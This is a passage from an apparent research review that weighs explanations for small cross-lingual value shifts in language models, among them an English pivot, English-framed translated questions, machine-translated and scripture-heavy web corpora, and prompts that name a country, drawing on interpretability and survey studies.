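Nouns and verbs passed through English most often. When Llama 3.1 continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for water, lake and sun appeared first in English, but "du" and "le" did not.

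The lens shows what a researcher can decode from a layer, but that information may play no part in producing the answer. Schut and colleagues therefore also changed the activations and observed the effect on the output. To make a model write about animals, for example, they calculated the difference between its activations for sentences about animals and for other sentences, then added this difference to the activations as the model wrote. This is called *steering*. Differences calculated from English sentences generally worked better than those from sentences in the output language. Schut and colleagues take this as evidence that the models choose topic-related words in an English-centred space.

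Steering a model with English-derived directions influences its output in other languages. But as in Xu and colleagues' experiment on value concepts, the English directions may work better than those from other languages only because they contain less random error.

### English words or shared concepts

Wendler and colleagues think the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts that all its languages share, rather than translating prompts into English. The lens can only express a concept as a token from the vocabulary, and because the model was trained on so much English, the nearest token is usually an English one. They also found that most of the information in the middle layers has no direct bearing on the next word, so the lens doesn't detect it.

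*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) tests how much the language a model appears to process text in depends on the method used to detect it, using up to 12 models and 27 languages. It compares the ordinary logit lens with two alternatives. The *tuned lens* first adjusts each layer's activations to resemble those of the last layer. The other method ignores vocabulary and finds the language whose typical activations are the closest match.

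The methods gave different results for the same activations, with the ordinary lens showing the most English. In the later layers of Llama 3.1, it still gave English a high probability when the comparison with typical activations already pointed to the language of the prompt. In Apertus, a more multilingual model, that comparison hardly ever pointed to English, even when it didn't match the language of the prompt.

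This weakens the claim that models work in English, but doesn't refute it. Wendler and colleagues avoided the tuned lens because it learns to predict the model's final output and would therefore hide any detour through English. Typical activations for a language may also reflect its script or how the model splits its words. Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge that none of the methods can be checked against a known correct answer.

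Experiments that copy activations from one prompt to another offer evidence that doesn't depend on decoding words. *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) copied activations between word-translation prompts, for example from a German-to-Italian prompt into a French-to-Chinese one. Bayazit and colleagues summarise the result as evidence that a word's meaning and the output language are partly separable inside the model.

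Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found that information about output language and information about meaning become available at different layers. They took sentences that Gemma 3 4B translates well in one language pair and badly in another, and copied activations from the good translation into the bad one, one layer at a time. When the good translation was into English, copying at layer 16 of 34 usually switched the output to English. Activations from an unrelated sentence worked equally well, so the copied activations must have carried an instruction about language rather than meaning. The content began to matter one layer later. On a reading test, copying activations from the same question in a language the model handled better raised accuracy from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With activations from a different question, accuracy stayed near the 25%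 expected from guessing. The model selected a particular non-English language only around layer 24. The researchers found the same order in two other models.

Some of the English that the lens detects may therefore be a default choice of output language, not an English version of the meaning. But English could still affect the model's values under the shared-concept reading. If a model represents "divorce" in the same way for every language, and most of its training text about divorce is English, the attitudes attached to that representation will be mostly English. The explanation for small value shifts depends on the attitudes being English, and depends little on whether the middle layers also resemble English words.

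### From a pivot to a small value shift

The argument that an English pivot produces the smallest value shifts in low-resource languages has three premises:

1. The model maps a question in any language to concepts that are close to English or shared with it.
2. The attitudes attached to those concepts come mainly from English text.
3. The model relies on this mapping more heavily in low-resource languages.

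Let *d* be the value shift a model would show if it answered only from what it had learned in the local language, and let *q* be the weight of the English-linked concepts in its actual answer:

value shift = (1 − *q*) × *d*

Suppose *d* is 4 points in both Japanese and Javanese. If *q* is 0.75 in both, the shift is 1 point in each language, so the pivot reduces both shifts equally. If *q* is instead 0.95 in Javanese, the Javanese shift is only 0.2 points. The hypothesis therefore depends on the third premise.

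The first premise has good support, at least in its weaker form, which allows for shared concepts. Besides the experiments already described, Schut and colleagues asked models for the capitals of countries and blended the activations for the same question in two languages. The answers stayed about as accurate and mainly changed in language, which suggests that the models store the fact in a form shared across languages.

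The evidence for the second premise is less direct. Schut and colleagues steered topics rather than attitudes, and a fact such as a country's capital is the same in every language. Weeber and colleagues' manifesto experiment is more direct evidence because it showed political attitudes carrying over from English, but only to languages with plenty of text.

In *Tears or Cheers?*, Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of seven languages, including Swahili, which emotion a person would feel in various scenes, and compared their answers with those of 17 models. For two of the models, they also varied the language of the prompt separately from the language of the data. On Japanese items with images, Gemma 3 27B agreed with Japanese speakers 44% of the time when prompted in English, 39% in Arabic and only 30% in Japanese. Dai and colleagues suggest that models may be using English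 as a hidden pivot. But if Gemma had converted every prompt into the same English-like form, the language of the prompt would have made no difference. The gap is more consistent with an incomplete pivot, or with weaker comprehension of Japanese instructions.

### Whether the pivot is stronger in low-resource languages

Models may pivot through English more strongly in languages with little training text, partly because they split words in those languages into more tokens. Wendler and colleagues noticed that when Llama 2 only had to repeat a word, the Chinese word became probable at least as early as the English one, while in French, German and Russian the English word came first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones. The researchers suggest that the pivot is weaker when a language has tokens for its own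 words. If so, it should be strong in a low-resource language such as Maltese. But this comparison covers only four languages and one simple task.

Differences between models also seem to support the premise. In the table of Mandarin results, the models trained on fewer languages passed more words through English, and Bayazit and colleagues found stronger English signals in Llama 2 than in Aya 23 or Apertus. But these comparisons concern each model's overall training mixture, so they don't show that a single model relies most on English for the languages with the least training text.

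Comparisons within a single model suggest the opposite. In Llama 3.1 70B, 58% of words in German and 57% in French passed through English, compared with 55% in Mandarin and 51% in Dutch. Schut and colleagues list German and French among the model's training languages, but not Mandarin or Dutch. The differences are small, and Takase and Honda's estimates suggest that the model was trained on some Chinese text. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) similarly found that, on reasoning problems, activations for high-resource languages were consistently more similar to the English ones than activations for low-resource languages were. The assistant axis that Yoo and colleagues measured follows the same trend.

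Low similarity to English doesn't prove that a model relies less on English, because noisy activations for Swahili could still lead to English attitudes. The measurements also concern reasoning and assistant behaviour, not values. Still, under the most natural form of the third premise, low-resource languages should be closer to English inside the model, but the available measurements show them further away.

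The success of explicit translation also casts some doubt on the premise. *No One Fits All* (2026) used a classifier to choose between prompting strategies for general-knowledge questions, including translating the question into English first. The classifier favoured translation for low-resource languages. Translating first would help little if models already converted low-resource prompts into English internally as well as they do when told to translate.

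No study described here uses value questions to measure the pivot in Burmese or Javanese. Bayazit and colleagues excluded very low-resource languages from the 27 they studied, and Schut and colleagues use "lower-resource" to describe Dutch and Mandarin.

### Reasoning written in English

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a model reasons in English about a Javanese question, it predicts the answer from both the question and the English reasoning. This effectively changes the prompt language partway through, even if the model's middle layers have no bias towards English.

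The language in which a model writes its reasoning doesn't show which language its middle layers use, or vice versa. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen 3, to Swallow, a model adapted to Japanese, and to CAT-Thinking, which writes its reasoning in Japanese. On exam questions in English, English tokens became dominant earlier in Qwen 3 than in the other two. Swallow and CAT-Thinking wrote in different languages but had similar proportions of English in most layers. They differed only in the last few, where Swallow moved towards English tokens and CAT-Thinking moved away from them.

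This form of pivot could plausibly be stronger in low-resource languages. A company could adopt a classifier like the one in *No One Fits All* to improve accuracy on factual questions. The system would then translate questions, including those about family or religion, more often from Burmese than from Spanish, so its value shifts might well be smaller in Burmese. Users and researchers might not know that the system was translating.

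Researchers can easily test the effect of written reasoning when the developer makes it visible. They can ask the same value questions in two sets of runs, instructing the model to reason in English in one and in the local language in the other. If English reasoning causes the small shifts, the shifts should be larger when the model reasons in the local language. Researchers would also need control questions with known answers, since a model may reason less competently in a language such as Burmese.

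### Questions translated from English

The wording of a test can also carry English assumptions into every language. In one question from an English-language advice forum, someone asks how to stop their father-in-law from entering their house unannounced. This assumes that the visits are an intrusion and that the writer is entitled to end them. A translation into Swahili keeps both assumptions. A model might have learned from Swahili text that relatives come and go freely, but the question is only about how to stop the visits, so what the model learned may never affect its answer.

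Good translation doesn't solve the problem. Dai and colleagues took more care than most researchers by having native speakers check their translations and supply the correct answers. But a model had first written the scenes in English, partly from English translations of Arabic and Japanese sources. The speakers could judge what someone would feel in a scene, but they didn't choose the scenes.

English framing may reduce value shifts in general without explaining why they would be smallest in low-resource languages. If a researcher translates the same questions into Japanese and Javanese, both versions have the same framing. That framing would produce a difference between the two languages only if the questions suited life in Java worse than life in Japan, which is possible, but researchers would have to show it.

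Framing is a bigger problem when comparing studies. Kharchenko and colleagues machine-translated their English dilemmas into all twelve of their low-resource languages, while Farid and colleagues used UniMoral dilemmas that came from speakers of six higher-resource languages. A smaller shift in the low-resource languages could therefore come from the questions rather than the languages. To separate these effects, researchers could collect some questions in English and others in the local language, translate each set into the other language, and ask all of them in both. If English framing reduces the shift, the shift should be larger for the questions that local speakers wrote.

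### Advice in twelve languages

*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (Won and Hu, August 2026) compared answers given in a language with answers that had explicitly passed through English. Won and Hu machine-translated 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English advice forum into twelve languages, and gave them to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Each model had to choose one of three courses of action: *confrontation* (raising the problem directly), *disengagement* (reducing contact) or *redirection* (a less direct approach, such as mediation or compromise).

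| How the model received the question | Confrontation | Redirection | Disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original English | 34.1% | 52.0% | 13.9% |
| Translated, then translated back into English | 35.4% | 50.3% | 14.3% |
| In the other language, with an instruction to answer in English | 30.1% | 54.6% | 15.3% |
| In the other language, with an instruction to answer in that language | 28.8% | 57.6% | 13.5% |
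| Original English, with an instruction to answer as a native speaker of the other language | 32.3% | 53.4% | 14.3% |

When the questions passed explicitly through English, the models recommended confrontation about as often as they did for the original questions. They recommended it less often when they received the questions in the other language. If the models had internally done the equivalent of translating into English, the second and fourth rows would be nearly the same, but they differ by 6.6 percentage points.

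Most of this difference, 5.3 points, appeared even when the models read the question in the other language but were told to answer in English. The language of the question therefore seems to matter more than the language of the answer. However, the final instruction and the three labels were always in English in this part of the experiment, so the models never had to write their choice in the other language.

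Translation errors are a possible alternative cause. The back-translated questions contain any errors that survived both translation steps, and the models still responded to them much as they did to the originals. But Won and Hu had selected the translations that best reproduced the original English when translated back, so the back-translations were bound to be close to it, even if the Korean was awkward.

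The gap varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended confrontation in 38.4% of cases after translation back into English, but in only 19.3% in the other languages. Translating users' questions into English for this model would make it recommend confrontation about twice as often. For Gemma 4 26B the figures were 26.1% and 25.5%, which is what a complete pivot would produce. But the averages could also be this close because changes on individual questions cancel out.

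The gap also varied between groups of languages:

| Languages | Confrontation after translation back into English | Confrontation in the language itself | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese | 33.0% | 23.0% | 10.0 points |
| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | 36.1% | 27.5% | 8.6 points |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | 35.3% | 30.7% | 4.6 points |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | 37.2% | 34.1% | 3.1 points |

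If models relied more on English as a pivot for languages with less text, Arabic and Persian should have had a small difference, since both have less text than German or Spanish. Their group had a larger difference than either European group, though cultural distance, script or translation quality could all have contributed. None of the twelve languages is low-resource. Won and Hu also did not ask speakers what they would advise, so it is unknown whether the less confrontational advice in Japanese is closer to what Japanese speakers would recommend.

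### A direct test

A researcher could test whether a model pivots through English in low-resource languages by extending this comparison to values survey questions in Swahili, Burmese and Javanese. The model would answer each question in the local language and again in English translation. If it pivots through English, the two answers should match to within the noise floor on every question, not just on average.

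The choice of translator matters, because a model that misreads a Burmese question will give a different answer to an accurate English translation of it, pivot or no pivot. Using both an independent translator and the model itself would help to separate the effects. In this invented example, the answers are on a 10-point scale:

| Version of the question | Mean answer |
|---|---|
| Original English | 8.0 |
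| Burmese, translated into English by a professional | 7.9 |
| Burmese, translated into English by the model | 6.5 |
| Burmese | 6.4 |

The model's answer falls by 1.4 points between the two English translations, so most of the 1.6-point raw shift comes from misreading the question and doesn't count against a pivot through English. The Burmese answer is almost identical to the answer the model gives to its own translation, as expected if the model pivots. The estimate of how much comes from misreading is only approximate, because a model may understand a question better when it has to translate it than when it only has to answer it.

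Matching answers can also arise without a pivot. A model might choose the midpoint of the scale for every version of a question, or alignment training might have taught it to give the same answer in all languages, as Labat and colleagues suspect for questions about gender equality. The test should therefore use questions on which the model's answers are known to change in at least some well-resourced languages. If the third premise is right, the difference between the local-language answer and the answer to the model's own translation should be smaller in Burmese than in Japanese, after allowing for the noise floor in each language and for how far each population's values are from those of English speakers.

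## Web text that carries little of the local culture

A model's answers in a language may stay close to its English ones because the text it learned from contains little about what the speakers value. This can happen even if the model has plenty of text in the language, understands the question and does not work through English. A machine translation of an American advice article into Swahili adds to the amount of Swahili text, but it still expresses the American author's attitudes. Resource level is usually an estimate of volume alone, so it misses this difference. The survey *Lost in Translation* (2023) defines a language's resources more broadly, by the quality and diversity of its text as well as the volume.

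The explanation assumes that models learn a community's values from text written by or about its members. If a language's web text is mostly translated from English, a prompt in that language will evoke much the same attitudes as an English prompt, and the value shift will be small.

The formula for scarce text, *d* × *n* / (*n* + *k*), treated all the text in a language as its speakers' own. Suppose instead that only a share *c* comes from speakers and the rest consists of translations from English. The translations pull the answer towards English, just as the carry-over from English text does:

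value shift = *d* × *c* × *n* / (*n* + *k*)

If the rest contains no attitudes at all (lists of bus stops, for example), it pulls in neither direction, and the shift is *d* × *cn* / (*cn* + *k*). The table gives the shift in points when *d* is 4:

| Text in the language | *n* = *k* | *n* = 10*k* | *n* = 100*k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from speakers | 2.0 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 25% from speakers, 75% without attitudes | 0.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
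| 25% from speakers, 75% translated from English | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

When three quarters of the text is translated from English, the shift never exceeds 1 point, however much text there is. Pages that express no attitudes only delay the shift's rise towards 4, so a language with many such pages is short of useful text even if its page count is high. The source language of translations also matters, because a page translated into Lombard from Italian would carry Italian attitudes, which could move the model's answer away from its English one.

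### Machine translation on the web

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) studied pages that Common Crawl collected between December 2017 and February 2020. They started from sentence pairs that earlier researchers had matched automatically across languages, and merged pairs that shared a sentence. If an English sentence had both a Spanish and a Portuguese match, for example, the three formed one group. This gave them 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages.

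Sentences in the ten languages with the most text existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for sentences in the ten languages with the least text. Thompson and colleagues used a program that estimates translation quality to score samples in eight translation directions, such as English to Japanese. The average score fell from 74.5 for sentences that existed in only two languages to 68.3 for those in eight or more. Poor translations into many languages probably come from machines, so Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation accounts for most of the translated text in lower-resource languages and a large part of all text in those languages.

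The second half of that conclusion is less certain. Of the sentences in the collection, 57.1% belonged to groups of three or more languages, but the collection contains only sentences that have a translation, so this is not a share of all sentences on the web. Thompson and colleagues had total sentence counts only for the 54 languages with the most text. At least 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French ones had a translation, and some of these were the originals. They could not calculate this share for the other 36 languages, which matter most to the hypothesis. Common Crawl may also overrepresent translated pages, because its program follows links and many websites link to versions of the same page in other languages.

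The topics of the translated text fit the explanation better than these percentages do. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 of the English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that existed in two languages and 40.1% of those in eight or more. When Thompson and colleagues looked up 100 of these widely translated sentences, most came from low-quality articles on subjects such as being taken more seriously at work or deciding to be happy. They found no sign that these articles had been translated into English, so the originals were probably in English. An article on deciding to be happy implies that happiness is largely a matter of individual choice. Values surveys include questions about happiness and work, so a model trained on thousands of such articles in Swahili could easily give American answers in Swahili.

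These figures exclude languages that translation software did not support at the time. The Wikimedia Foundation's translation service, launched in 2023, covers more than 200 languages, including over 70 that previously had no machine translation, according to *Small wikis in the age of AI* (2026), a post on the Wikimedia community's blog, Diff.

### Mislabelled and unusable pages

*Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021) examined 205 collections of text, each in one language, from five public datasets. Fifty-one volunteers read about 100 lines from each collection and marked whether the text was in the right language and made sense. In 87 collections, less than half of the sample was usable, and in 15 none of it was.

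Kreutzer and colleagues found most of the failures in collections of sentence pairs, which are used to train translation systems. Language models learn mainly from ordinary text in one language. In the two datasets of ordinary text, 20 of 99 collections were less than half usable, compared with 67 of the 106 collections of sentence pairs. But smaller collections tended to be of lower quality. In mC4, a filtered version of Common Crawl in 101 languages, the rank correlation between size and quality was 0.66. Much of the Shona text in mC4 was really Kinyarwanda, and much of the Hawaiian was Twi, a language of Ghana. In another dataset, taken from the website of the Jehovah's Witnesses, 48 of the 417 language labels were for sign languages, although the text under them was mostly English or Spanish.

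Kreutzer and colleagues did not measure how much of the text was machine-translated, and they asked volunteers to be lenient, so a fluent Shona translation of an English advertisement would have counted as good Shona.

In *MameLoshnLM*, Katz, Goldman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the Yiddish part of mC4 was machine-translated. They looked for web addresses showing that Yiddish was one of many automatically generated versions of a site, ran a second language detector, and inspected hundreds of sites by hand. Of about 144,000 pages, 42.2% were genuine Yiddish, at least 29.8% were machine-translated, and 21.9% were Hebrew. A model learns no Yiddish from the Hebrew pages, so only the other two figures matter for the formula, and *c* is at most 0.59. With *d* at 4, the ceiling on the shift would be about 2.3 points, well below 4 but far from zero. By this estimate, even a badly contaminated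 corpus contains a good deal of text from which a model could learn Yiddish speakers' values.

The Lombard language of northern Italy and southern Switzerland is worse off. Signoroni and Rychlý (2026), in *Chi nas dal soch el sent de legn*, had a native speaker label 100 examples from each of several collections, including three of ordinary web text:

| Collection | Usable | Boilerplate | Wrong language or not language |
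|---|---|---|---|
| Glot500 | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| HPLT 3.0 | 12% | 1% | 87% |
| CulturaX | 7% | 93% | 0% |

Nearly all the boilerplate in CulturaX came from short Wikipedia articles that bots had written about towns and public transport stations. In HPLT 3.0, much of the text labelled Lombard was in neighbouring languages such as Romansh and Piedmontese. A corpus like this has a hidden shortage of text, the problem in the second row of the earlier table, and provides little evidence on whether translation suppresses value shifts.

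Larger languages do better in the same collection. For *HPLT 3.0* (2025), speakers of 23 languages inspected an average of 348 documents each. Few documents were in the wrong language, except in Bosnian, where most were Serbian, and Asturian, where many were Spanish. The speakers also marked unnatural text, including very obvious machine translation, but they disagreed about what counted. One Czech speaker marked 34% of documents and another 1%. Judgments that differ this much cannot give a reliable estimate of *c*, and fewer translations will look unnatural as translation software improves.

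### Wikipedias with few local writers

Thompson and colleagues note that developers often include Wikipedia several times in a model's training data because they consider it high-quality text. A small Wikipedia edition may therefore influence a model more than its size suggests.

Cebuano, a language of the Philippines, has a Wikipedia with over six million articles, but a single bot wrote almost all of them. Counting Wikipedia pages, as Joshi and colleagues did, therefore greatly overstates how much Cebuano speakers have written. Gujarati has tens of millions of speakers, but in May 2026 its Wikipedia had about 30,800 articles and only 84 active editors, according to Diff.

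MIT Technology Review's *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (2025) describes how Kenneth Wehr, who grew up in Germany, took over the Greenlandic Wikipedia. He began by deleting nearly everything in it because he thought it had no chance of surviving otherwise. Greenlanders of all ages speak and write their language every day, so the state of its Wikipedia reflected who had been editing it rather than how much people used the language.

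Malayalam Wikipedia has thousands of translated articles. In one, translation software translated the surname of the cricketer Everton Weekes as the Malayalam word for "weeks". In another, it translated a textbook author's name, Lawn, as the word for a patch of grass. Such errors stayed up for years because the sentences otherwise read like normal Malayalam and there were too few editors to check them, according to Diff's *An AI bot for polishing Malayalam Wikipedia articles* (2026).

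Translation with human supervision produces better articles. In three years, the number of articles that editors of Indian-language Wikipedias had made with a tool called Content Translation rose from under 11,000 to 59,641, and other editors delete these less often than articles written from scratch. The lower deletion rate is good evidence of quality, but it doesn't show that the articles reflect local culture. An accurate Gujarati translation of an English article on marriage still presents the subject as its English-speaking authors did. Encyclopaedias are also a poor source of values in any language, because their editors try to describe opinions without endorsing them. A model can learn from a neutral article that divorce is legal in a country without learning how people there feel about it.

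### Who writes, and what stays off the web

People can also keep a language alive without putting much of it on public websites. Lombard has about 3.5 million speakers, but Signoroni and Rychlý describe it as mainly a spoken language, used in informal settings alongside standard Italian. When speakers do write it, they often improvise the spelling. Family conversations about how to treat a grandmother or whether a cousin should marry seldom reach a web crawl in any language, but English speakers also discuss these things at length on public forums, where a model can learn from them. Fon, which has millions of speakers in Benin and neighbouring countries, is an extreme case. *The AI Revolution Is Crushing Thousands of Languages* reports that Bonaventure Dossou, whose mother speaks Fon, found it described as "a fictional language" in a popular model's output.

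Yiddish has far more native writing than a web crawl suggests. Katz and colleagues assembled a new corpus of 915 million words, about three times as many as mC4 labels as Yiddish. Scanned books supplied 723 million of the words, and two discussion forums supplied 177 million. Wikipedia supplied under 3 million, so a developer who relied on it for genuine Yiddish would miss almost all of this text.

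Native text may still misrepresent the speakers. Most of the Yiddish books date from the last hundred years, so many of their authors' attitudes are decades old. Nearly all the usable Lombard text is in western varieties, so eastern speakers are almost absent. A model trained on such text could have a large raw shift and a small directed shift, because the people who write in a language can differ from the people a survey would question.

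### Scripture and official documents

Web corpora for the smallest languages often consist largely of religious text and encyclopaedia articles. *FineWeb2* (2025) describes a web corpus covering 1,868 language-script pairs. In about 70% of these pairs, more than half of the documents come from websites connected with the Bible or Wikipedia.

Scripture is a translation too, but it is full of judgments about family, sex, authority and God, which are also major subjects in values surveys. A corpus heavy in scripture should therefore move a model's answers towards religious values. Suppose a model asked in English how justifiable divorce is answers 8 out of 10, and scripture alone would lower that rating to 2. If half the text in a language is scripture, the other half is translated English web text, and *n* equals *k*, the rating falls by 6 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.5 points. If the speakers approve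 of divorce less than Americans do, the directed shift is positive, even though the model has learned nothing from them.

This prediction can be checked because many of these languages share much the same Bible. If scripture determines a model's answers, they should shift in the same direction whether the speakers are mostly Christian, Muslim or Buddhist. If the speakers' own writing matters more, the answers should differ between these groups. No study described here makes that comparison. A model might also treat scripture as a distinct kind of writing and not apply its judgments to a survey question in modern prose. Many of the corpora have fewer than 20 documents, so a model may be unable to answer questions in these languages at all.

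Official documents raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Kreutzer and colleagues' examples of correct text include the title of South Africa's constitution in Northern Sotho. The constitution forbids discrimination based on sexual orientation, but that is poor evidence of what most Northern Sotho speakers think about homosexuality.

### Fine-tuning on different kinds of text

Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova (2024), in *The Echoes of Multilinguality*, tested how different texts affect a model's answers to value questions. They *fine-tuned* mT5-small, a model with 0.3 billion parameters that its developers had trained on mC4. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a small additional set of text. They then counted how many of the model's answers changed.

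The researchers turned World Values Survey questions into 237 sentences with a gap and two possible words to fill it, such as "important" and "unimportant". The model completed them in 13 languages, including German, Persian, Urdu and Tagalog, before and after fine-tuning on 2,000 sentences. These came from English news articles, Wikipedia, the Bible and the Quran. All but the news had been translated by people into Persian, Korean, Hindi and Russian, and the researchers fine-tuned on one language at a time.

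After fine-tuning on news or Wikipedia sentences, 7% to 35% of the answers changed, depending on the languages and the source. After fine-tuning on the Bible or the Quran, 9% to 43% changed. Persian answers changed most with every text. These figures compare answers in the same language before and after fine-tuning, so they do not measure how far a model's answers are from its English ones.

The Wikipedia sentences contain little about values, so the number of answers they changed is a rough baseline for noise. Religious text changed somewhat more answers, but the ranges overlap heavily. Among the news sources, Reuters, which the researchers chose as politically neutral, tended to change more answers than the left-leaning *New Yorker* or the right-leaning Fox News. If changes depended mainly on the attitudes in a text, the neutral sources should have changed the fewest answers.

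Choenni and colleagues conclude that the amount of text mattered more than its source or language. Fine-tuning on 10,000 sentences instead of 2,000 usually changed more answers, although it sometimes changed fewer German ones. They also traced each changed answer to the 100 training sentences that had influenced it most. When fine-tuning in two languages changed the same answer, fewer than 5% of the influential sentences were translations of each other. If a sentence's content had caused the change, its versions in both languages should have been influential. The researchers therefore suggest that content "might not be the main reason" for the changes.

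Content seemed to matter for questions about religion. The effects of the different sources differed most on these questions, which suggests that the Bible and the Quran affected the model in different ways. But a count of changed answers cannot show whether the model became more religious.

The answers also changed easily. With 10,000 sentences, Urdu replaced Persian as the least stable language. Between 52% and 59% of its answers changed, compared with 18% to 36% in the other languages. Random guesses between two words would change half the time, about as often as the Urdu answers did. A model that is only slightly more likely to answer "important" than "unimportant" can switch after training on almost anything.

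The experiment is weak evidence against the importance of content. mT5-small is tiny by current standards and had no alignment training, and its answers agreed poorly with human surveys both before and after fine-tuning. A larger model with stronger associations might be affected more by a text's content and less by further training itself. All 13 languages also had at least 10,000 Wikipedia articles, so the experiment left out the languages with the least text.

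### Comparing equal amounts of text

To separate the effects of content and quantity, researchers would have to vary one and hold the other constant. Yiddish would suit such an experiment because Katz and colleagues have already sorted its web text by origin. They also continued training Llama 3.1 8B on their new corpus, after which it wrote more natural Yiddish. However, the new corpus changed both the amount and the content of the training text, and they tested the model's language skills, not its values.

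A researcher could fine-tune three copies of one model on half a million words of Yiddish each, using forum posts for the first, the Yiddish translation of the Hebrew Bible for the second, and machine-translated advice articles for the third. All three would answer the same survey in Yiddish and English. If translated text keeps value shifts small, the forum posts should increase the shift and the advice articles should leave it almost unchanged. The Bible should mainly affect answers about religion, family and sex. If only the amount of text matters, all three shifts should grow about equally.

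Fine-tuning more copies of the model on other samples of forum posts would give the noise floor. Even then, a small shift would not prove that the posts lacked cultural signal, because a model can contain local knowledge that does not appear in its ordinary answers.

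## What happens when the prompt names the country

A model may contain a good deal of information about what Tanzanians value and show none of it when someone asks a question in Swahili. Researchers can look for this information by adding a country label to an English prompt. Suppose a model answers 8 in English and 7.8 in Swahili, but 5 when the English prompt tells it to answer as a Tanzanian would. If Tanzanians average 4, the model contains some information about their values that the Swahili prompt did not bring out. If the labelled answer is still about 8, the model either lacks that information or does not use it.

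The full test has four versions of each question, in English and in the local language, with and without the label. Of the four explanations, only weak comprehension predicts that the label will work much better in English. A model that gives default answers in Swahili because it understands the language poorly should also give them when the Swahili prompt names Tanzania. Scarce text, an English pivot and a lack of cultural signal all allow the label to work about equally well in both languages, because the model can use what it learned about Tanzania from English text.

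### Ten models in eleven languages

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Bulté and Rigouts Terryn used a design close to this one. They asked ten models 63 questions (24 from the VSM and 39 from the WVS) in eleven languages, and paired each language with one country, such as Persian with Iran. They used official translations where these existed, and native speakers checked the prompts. With four variants of each prompt, they collected 332,640 answers.

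| Prompt language | Perspective the prompt asks for | Valid replies |
|---|---|---|
| Local | None | 89.7% |
| Local | A human | 92.7% |
| Local | A person from the country | 95.0% |
| English | A person from the country | 96.6% |

The researchers excluded prompts that specified no perspective from their main analysis because the models answered them sometimes as people and sometimes as programs. Their evidence on language therefore comes from prompts that asked for a human's perspective. Those prompts contain an instruction of the same form as the country label, so the label's effect doesn't come merely from adding a sentence.

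Both the prompt's language and naming the country changed the answers. On average, the models' answers varied about as much between countries as people's answers do, so raw shifts in these languages were not especially small. But the variation only partly matched the human pattern. Even when the prompt named the country, the models leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. They gave fairly neutral answers on most topics and progressive ones on a few, such as social tolerance.

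Naming the country brought the answers closer to those of the local population than using the local language did. Doing both was no more effective than naming the country in English, which surprised the researchers. If weak comprehension were the main obstacle in these languages, naming the country should have worked clearly worse in them than in English, but there is no sign of that. However, weak comprehension could still be cancelling out a benefit from the local language. Suppose naming the country in English moves an answer from 8 to 6, and naming it in the local language would move the answer to 5.5 if the model fully understood the prompt. If the model understands the prompt 80% of the time and otherwise gives its original English answer of 8, the mean is 0.8 × 5.5 + 0.2 × 8, which is also 6.

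Rates of valid replies are a poor guide to comprehension. For prompts that asked for a human perspective, they were as follows:

| Language | All ten models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 96.9% | 95.6% | 92.3% |
| English | 95.8% | 68.1% | 90.9% |
| Arabic | 95.7% | 79.6% | 87.7% |
| Hindi | 94.4% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Dutch | 94.0% | 64.3% | 81.0% |
| Turkish | 93.6% | 68.2% | 88.5% |
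| German | 92.2% | 67.3% | 71.9% |
| Portuguese | 90.7% | 57.2% | 65.9% |
| Chinese | 89.4% | 42.3% | 70.4% |
| Persian | 88.9% | 96.2% | 36.5% |
| Russian | 88.4% | 37.6% | 78.0% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a valid reply to every Hindi prompt but to only 68.1% of the English ones. This is more likely because its training to decline personal questions carried over poorly to Hindi than because it understood Hindi better. Qwen gave a valid reply to every prompt in every language.

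None of the eleven languages is low-resource in the scheme that Yoo and colleagues use, though Kharchenko and colleagues classify Hindi as low-resource. The models are also old. They include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B, and the runs took place between November 2024 and April 2025.

### Whether the language adds anything to the label

Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, found that the effects of the prompt's language and of naming the country add together. They asked eight models 144 WVS questions and had each model give a percentage for every answer option. They scored how closely these percentages matched the survey's, with 1 meaning identical.

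| Prompt | China, average | China, GPT-5 | Germany, average | Germany, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Local language | 0.837 | 0.860 | 0.861 | 0.880 |
| English with label | 0.836 | 0.895 | 0.861 | 0.913 |
| Local language with label | 0.859 | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.913 |

For China, the language and the label each raised the average score by a little over 0.02, and together by 0.047. But GPT-5, the newest model, scored almost the same in either language once the prompt had a label, as we would expect from *LLMs and Cultural Values*. GPT-4, by contrast, gained 0.037 from the Chinese language and only 0.010 from the label. The effect of language therefore depends heavily on the model, and these results may not hold for languages with far less text than Chinese or German.

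### Ten dilemmas in four versions

In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with all four versions of the prompt. The prompts were ten requests for advice, including one from someone whose family is pressing for an arranged marriage. The label was a single sentence, such as "I am from India." Two other language models scored each of the 840 replies from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). The average score for English prompts without a label was 4.23.

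| Country and language | Language only | Label only (in English) | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, Hindi | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.93 |
| Japan, Japanese | 3.90 | 3.50 | 3.63 |
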